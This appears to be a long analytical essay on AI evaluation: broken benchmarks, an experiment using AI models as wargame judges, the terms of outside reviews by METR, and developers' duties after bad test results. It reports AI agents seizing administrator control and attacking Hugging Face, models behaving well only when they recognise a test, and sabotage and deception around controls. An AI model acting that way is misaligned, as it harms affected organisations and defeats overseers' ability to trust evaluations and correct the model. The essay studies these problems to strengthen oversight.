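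A single benchmark can contain both kinds of error. In SWE-Bench Pro, models add features to real software, and hidden tests mark the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If that estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if every task they failed was broken.

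*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it has similar faults, and OpenAI has now withdrawn that recommendation.

### Wargame adjudication for AI judges

Most research on judge models, which grade open-ended work, is about which model to use or how to word the rubric. Epstein, a Monash University researcher who founded a wargaming consultancy, asks how much freedom the judge should have, a question Prussian officers were arguing about in the 1870s.

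Epstein matches eleven practices with problems in AI evaluation. Three of the eleven are his own additions, and his experiment bears on only six. These five show the idea:

| Wargaming lesson | Problem in AI evaluation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The umpire is the dominant player | The judge and the rubric's author shape the result, and nobody reports how much | Report the judge's share of the variation in scores |
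| Umpires lose track of their assumptions | The judge gives a verdict without a reason | Record every reason and have people check a sample |
| One way of adjudicating is not enough | Testers use one judge and one rubric | Use several judges and report where they disagree |
| "Not sure" is informative | Testers drop abstentions or count them as failures | Score abstentions separately |
| Methods that assume understanding prevent discovery | Rubrics tuned for agreement miss honest refusals and deceptive shortcuts | Say how the test balances agreement against discovery |

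To test the choice of method, Epstein took nine games from an exercise about the attack on Hugging Face and what investigators could prove afterwards. In each game, seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script through six monthly turns. The games paired each of three standards of evidence with each of three sets of dice rolls. Each game contained 42 player actions, for a total of 378.

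For every action, the script gives the player's estimate of the odds and the arguments for and against success. An adjudicator sets a target and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. Epstein kept the actions and the rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator, using four methods:

- *Rigid*: a rulebook calculates the target and the modifier.
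- *Semi-rigid*: a judge model starts from the rulebook's numbers, may adjust them within limits and must explain why.
- *Free*: a judge model sets the numbers itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim.
- *Panel*: four models from different developers rule freely, and the median of their odds decides.

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each served as the single judge. In AI evaluation, rigid adjudication corresponds to a fixed scoring rule, semi-rigid adjudication to a rubric that the judge may adjust, and free adjudication to an overall grade. Epstein thinks the usual practice of having a judge read a rubric and then pick a score is closest to free adjudication.

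### One ruling, worked through

Suppose a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance. The rulebook sets the target as follows:

target = (100 − stated odds) / 5 + 1 = (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9

In Epstein's example, the rulebook also adds 2 to the roll, so a roll of 10 becomes 12 and the action succeeds. Gemini, ruling freely on the same action, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same roll fails.

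The player succeeds on a roll of 7 or more under the rulebook, a 70 per cent chance, but needs 12 or more under Gemini's ruling, a 45 per cent chance. The outcome differs only if the die shows 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. Counting changed outcomes therefore misses most cases in which two judges disagree about the odds.

### What changed when the judge changed

Epstein ran each single judge again on the same actions, to see how often it would contradict its own earlier rulings.

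| Adjudicator | Outcomes changed on a second run | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 0% | 271 | – |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 258 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 279 | 18 |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 280 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 251 | 44 |
| Four-model panel | not repeated | 279 | 40 |

Running the same judge a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it adjusted the rulebook's numbers, and 14 to 16 per cent when it ruled freely. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. For a developer, the choice between two judges may therefore matter less than the variation between runs of the same judge.

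Unsurprisingly, a judge with a starting number varies less than one without, but copying the rulebook's number doesn't fully explain the difference. In the semi-rigid games, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 93 per cent of its rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8. Anyone who compared only the success rates, 72 and 74 per cent, would have concluded that the panel and the rulebook nearly always agreed. Anthropic's automated auditor lost evidence of sabotage in much the same way when it averaged its scores.

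Some of the exercise's conclusions varied much more than others between adjudicators and between repeat runs. One of the less stable conclusions was that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work. It depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it happened went from six under the rulebook to nine under the panel. Every judge that Epstein ran twice gave a different number the second time. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents was more stable. It depended on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine games on each adjudicator's first run and in eight on one of the repeats.

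Human umpires can flag rulings they doubt, but Epstein's AI judges gave little indication of which of their rulings were doubtful. The panel's members disagreed about as much on rulings that matched the rulebook's outcome as on those that didn't, with a correlation of 0.02. They could also answer "not sure", but the lowest confidence they reported in 1,511 rulings was 0.56, above the 0.4 cut-off for that answer, so asking them how sure they are evidently can't replace running them twice.

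The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. It also covers only one scenario and ran on software from Epstein's own consultancy, the Long Game Project, which could profit if more people adopted these methods. Epstein says the experiment's relevance to ordinary rubric grading has been argued but not yet shown. The finding that giving a judge a starting number makes rulings more consistent will probably carry over, but the percentages may not.

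### Agreement and discovery

Semi-rigid judging looks better than free judging if consistency is the only measure, but a scorer that misses the same thing every time is also consistent. For example, the program that timed o3's routine would have given it the same excellent mark on every run.

Suppose judges are grading plans to stop the brigade in the harbour example from sailing. A strict rubric gives a point each for missiles, mines, submarines and sabotage of the cranes. Every judge gives zero to a plan to hire away the tug crews, so their scores agree perfectly. Under a looser rubric, the judges score only how likely the plan is to work. One gives the tug plan 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3. This looks like poor grading, but it at least gives the organisers a reason to take a second look at the plan.

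Other research supports parts of this worry. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that judges can agree on a flawed reading of a rubric, and that a rubric that works on ordinary answers may still give high scores to answers written to exploit its wording. In one example from Epstein's own benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor checking the answer key agreed with them rather than with the original policy document.

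Vague rubrics cause problems too. If a rubric asks for answers that are both safe and concise but doesn't rank the two, the judge has to decide which matters more, and better reasoning can't recover a ranking that the rubric's author never set. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges often make such choices without disclosing them, and proposes that they declare the rule they used.

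None of these papers measures whether stricter rubrics make judges miss good actions that nobody foresaw. Epstein's experiment doesn't either, because he didn't plant any unexpected action of known merit in the script. He has proposed, but not run, a test that would use a public medical evaluation with its rubric written at three levels of detail. The answers would include planted behaviour that is legitimate but missing from the rubric, such as an honest refusal, a correct action the rubric's author hadn't listed, or a decision to refer an urgent case to someone else. Epstein predicts that as the rubric gets more detailed, judges will agree with each other more and notice less of the planted behaviour.

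The prediction is plausible, but the trade-off may be avoidable. A judge could apply a strict rubric for the score and separately report anything the rubric doesn't cover. The test would be more useful if it also included this arrangement, with some ordinary answers mixed in to show how often judges report something that isn't there.

### The adjudication statement

Epstein wants every AI-graded evaluation to publish an "adjudication statement", a paragraph on how the grading worked. It has eight items:

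- how far the judge may depart from the rubric, whether it may abstain, and how abstentions count
- the exact judge model, its settings and the software around it
- the text of the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the items
- how often different judges agree
- how much of the final score, or of the variation in scores, depends on the judge
- how many rulings people checked, who they were and how often they disagreed
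- how many rulings each main conclusion rests on
- how many rulings change when the same judge grades the work again

The fifth item is easiest to supply if testers split the score between a program and a judge. Suppose the program awards 85 of 100 points by checking facts, such as whether the agent stayed within its budget, and the judge awards the other 15. Replacing the judge can then change a model's total by at most 15 points. That could still reverse the order of two models with similar totals, or push one of them over a safety threshold.

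Epstein says testers can fill in every item except the last from records they already keep, and the last needs only one repeat run. His own statement has gaps. He did not record the exact model versions or some of their settings, and no human checked the rulings. Many other papers probably omit these details too, since even a paper about reporting them did.

The statement also leaves out the problem that Opus 4.5 exposed. Even if Sierra had answered all eight questions about the airline task, the upgrade would still have appeared only as a failure. Epstein's list of wargaming practices recommends reporting how a test balances agreement against discovery, but no item in the statement covers this. A ninth item could report how many actions fell outside the rubric and how the testers scored them.

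## Limits on AI testers, and what becomes of their findings

Even a complete adjudication statement would cover only the grading. The white cell in Millennium Challenge also decided what Red could try, what each side saw and when play would stop. When outsiders evaluate a leading AI model, its developer holds most of these powers and also owns the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", partly to confirm their own safety claims.

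### Terms of outside access

METR took part in reviews at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, on rather different terms.

The OpenAI review concerned the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July the three reviewers, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for the review to address, including what the agents' instructions were, how they reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

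OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. It told the reviewers that a model first took administrator control of the software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, but that is only the part that nearly all the transcripts came from. The agreement excluded the agents' message boards in May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were any good. The reviewers could therefore explain how the agents organised themselves, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

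The reviewers had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. They were never able to run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers, so they could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

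The Anthropic review assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the review's length and staffing, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the rules on publication.

| | OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: the speed of AI research |
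|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Three people, six days | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, 12 August to 29 October |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff, about 15 interviews |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| What reviewers could still disclose | The terms of the review, and whether anything important was missing | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
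| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Who decides what to do next | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The review at OpenAI took at most 18 person-days and the one at Anthropic took nearly 140, but the public saw less of the evidence from the longer review. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic then removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from omissions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

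Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But the public still has to take most of the argument on trust. METR has tried to make such gaps easier to judge. When it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, it read the full text and assessed how broad the deletions were, whether the stated reasons for them held up, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected the conclusions (METR, 2026). Readers can learn from this roughly how much is missing.

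Testers who can enter a company only by invitation have a reason to stay welcome, whatever their contracts say, much as a wargame director has a reason to please the sponsor. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. To their credit, they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

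The terms for outside evaluators improved during 2026. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions, though according to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026), it can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators.

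### Models that recognise a test

Everyone in a wargame knows it is a game, and the umpires can allow for that. An AI model may or may not realise that it is being tested, and the testers may be unable to tell whether it has. If the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

In 2025, models were already fairly good at spotting tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it.

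Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, came closer to answering the second question. The model's responses mentioned being tested in about 13 per cent of an automated auditor's transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. At least part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on detecting the test.

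The problem has since grown. In February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. METR raised a similar concern in its review of the sabotage report on that model, according to a summary by PulseAugur. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

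Most of these figures come from what models write, which is uncertain evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic explained several incidents in its cybersecurity exercises by citing what Claude had written about its beliefs, but in September it withdrew part of that explanation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company as regretting "such strong claims about what Claude believed". For the new diagnosis, Anthropic's researchers generated alternative continuations of the transcripts and examined the model's internal activity. A model can recognise a test without writing so, and it can write that a situation is fake but act as it does for other reasons. Counting such remarks therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often suspicion of a test affects a model's behaviour.

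Recognition can remove most of the value of a clean result. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would sabotage real work. Their test catches a saboteur 90 per cent of the time if the saboteur takes the test for real work, and never if it recognises the test. An honest model always passes. If saboteurs never recognise the test, a pass reduces the chance of sabotage to

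0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent.

If they recognise it 80 per cent of the time, a saboteur passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance of sabotage falls only to

0.2 × 0.82 / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8) = 17 per cent.

Ten different tests would lower that figure to about 3 per cent if the saboteur had to recognise each one separately. But if a single clue, such as an invented company name that appears in every test, reveals all ten, the figure stays at about 17 per cent however many times the model passes.

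A bad result is more reliable, though not completely. A model may attack a system because it believes the system is fake, and might have held back if it had thought it was real. But testers shouldn't assume it would have held back, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway in the edited transcript.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. Cutting models off from the internet, as Anthropic did after its incidents, works against this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, writing in a personal capacity, says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. Realism doesn't solve this problem, because a model could learn the right answers to those tests without working out that it is being tested.

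### What developers must do after a bad result

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model mostly has to follow rules it wrote itself. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked danger, and during development too if it reaches "Critical". The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and still protect the public better than the rival does.

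Anthropic previously promised in its policy to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. It added in a footnote that it might lower those safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, such a threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

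Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones, and loses influence over rules and the chance to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that halting its own training wouldn't really have helped anyone. Another argument for discretion is that a threshold written two years in advance may measure the wrong thing, in which case a binding rule would stop a safe model or pass a dangerous one.

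The argument about rivals is strongest if the rivals would carry on and are less careful. But every leading company can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them stops. A promise to pause only if competitors also pause would answer the worry about acting alone, but somebody would have to check that the competitors had paused. The second argument supports revising thresholds and giving the reasons publicly more than it supports leaving the decision open until the result is known.

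AI companies have sometimes shown restraint when the decision was left to them. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after their incidents in 2026. But nobody outside the companies could have forced them to do it, or could decide when they should speed up again.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much depends on who reads the evidence. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

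In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's longer assessment. It seemed to her that Anthropic had already crossed the line its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

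More measurement might not settle whether the threshold of 2 was crossed. METR's best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company can report a figure on either side of 2 in good faith. A threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as counting it as crossed once the upper end of the interval exceeds it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, supplied the data and made the first judgement, while METR could only publish its disagreement. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

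Outside reviewers do change what companies write. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and expected the company to revise the public text as METR's updated review had anticipated. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not by the time it came out.

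The law adds some duties, but few follow directly from a test result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a promise to pause only as long as the company keeps it in the framework.

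The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as such an incident if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. The exception is sensible, because developers might otherwise avoid looking for deception, but it means they may not have to report the most alarming result of a well-designed test. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

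The EU's rules have more force. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also agree not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable. This is the closest these laws and codes come to a duty to stop after a bad result, but the signatories define "unacceptable" themselves, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

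### Rehearsing a response

Armed forces also practise responding to surprises they can't foresee. An army that has never thought of an attack on its tugboat crews can still practise finding out why its ships haven't left port and deciding who may change the plan.

The best-documented games about AI deal with strategy over several years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, in four teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions in its own words and divided its research effort between two lines of AI development. Teams committed to their choices before learning what the others had done, and they could keep those choices secret. A facilitator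 then decided the results, using scores for money and for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

This is semi-rigid adjudication of the kind Meckel proposed in 1873. The facilitators had to judge for themselves whether a government could nationalise a company, or how safe a newly built AI system was.

In the games, companies usually ended up racing one another. Firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and governments mostly reacted late. Teams commonly stole one another's models or research secrets, and players who were losing a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which players found difficult because they deceived one another so often.

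These findings are plausible, but the number 43 makes them look firmer than they are. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so the races that developed are unsurprising. The three people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They relied partly on memory because they had filled in record forms for only 17 sessions. Many players came from groups already worried about AI. As with SIGMA, repeated results could reflect the views of the people controlling the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as mainly educational.

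Players in Intelligence Rising do not have to find the engineer who can switch off a test at three in the morning. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run exercises closer to that problem. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry practised responding to an AI security incident, and CISA held a second exercise that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information during such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, and a company can share only what it knows. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

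A developer could rehearse that situation without predicting how its next model will misbehave. A colleague posing as a small company would report strange traffic, and the developer would time how long staff took to trace it to a particular test, stop the test and call the company back. Staff could compare the result with the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Announcing the drill in advance would probably make the response faster than it would normally be, because staff would be expecting the report. No leading developer seems to have published the results of such a drill.
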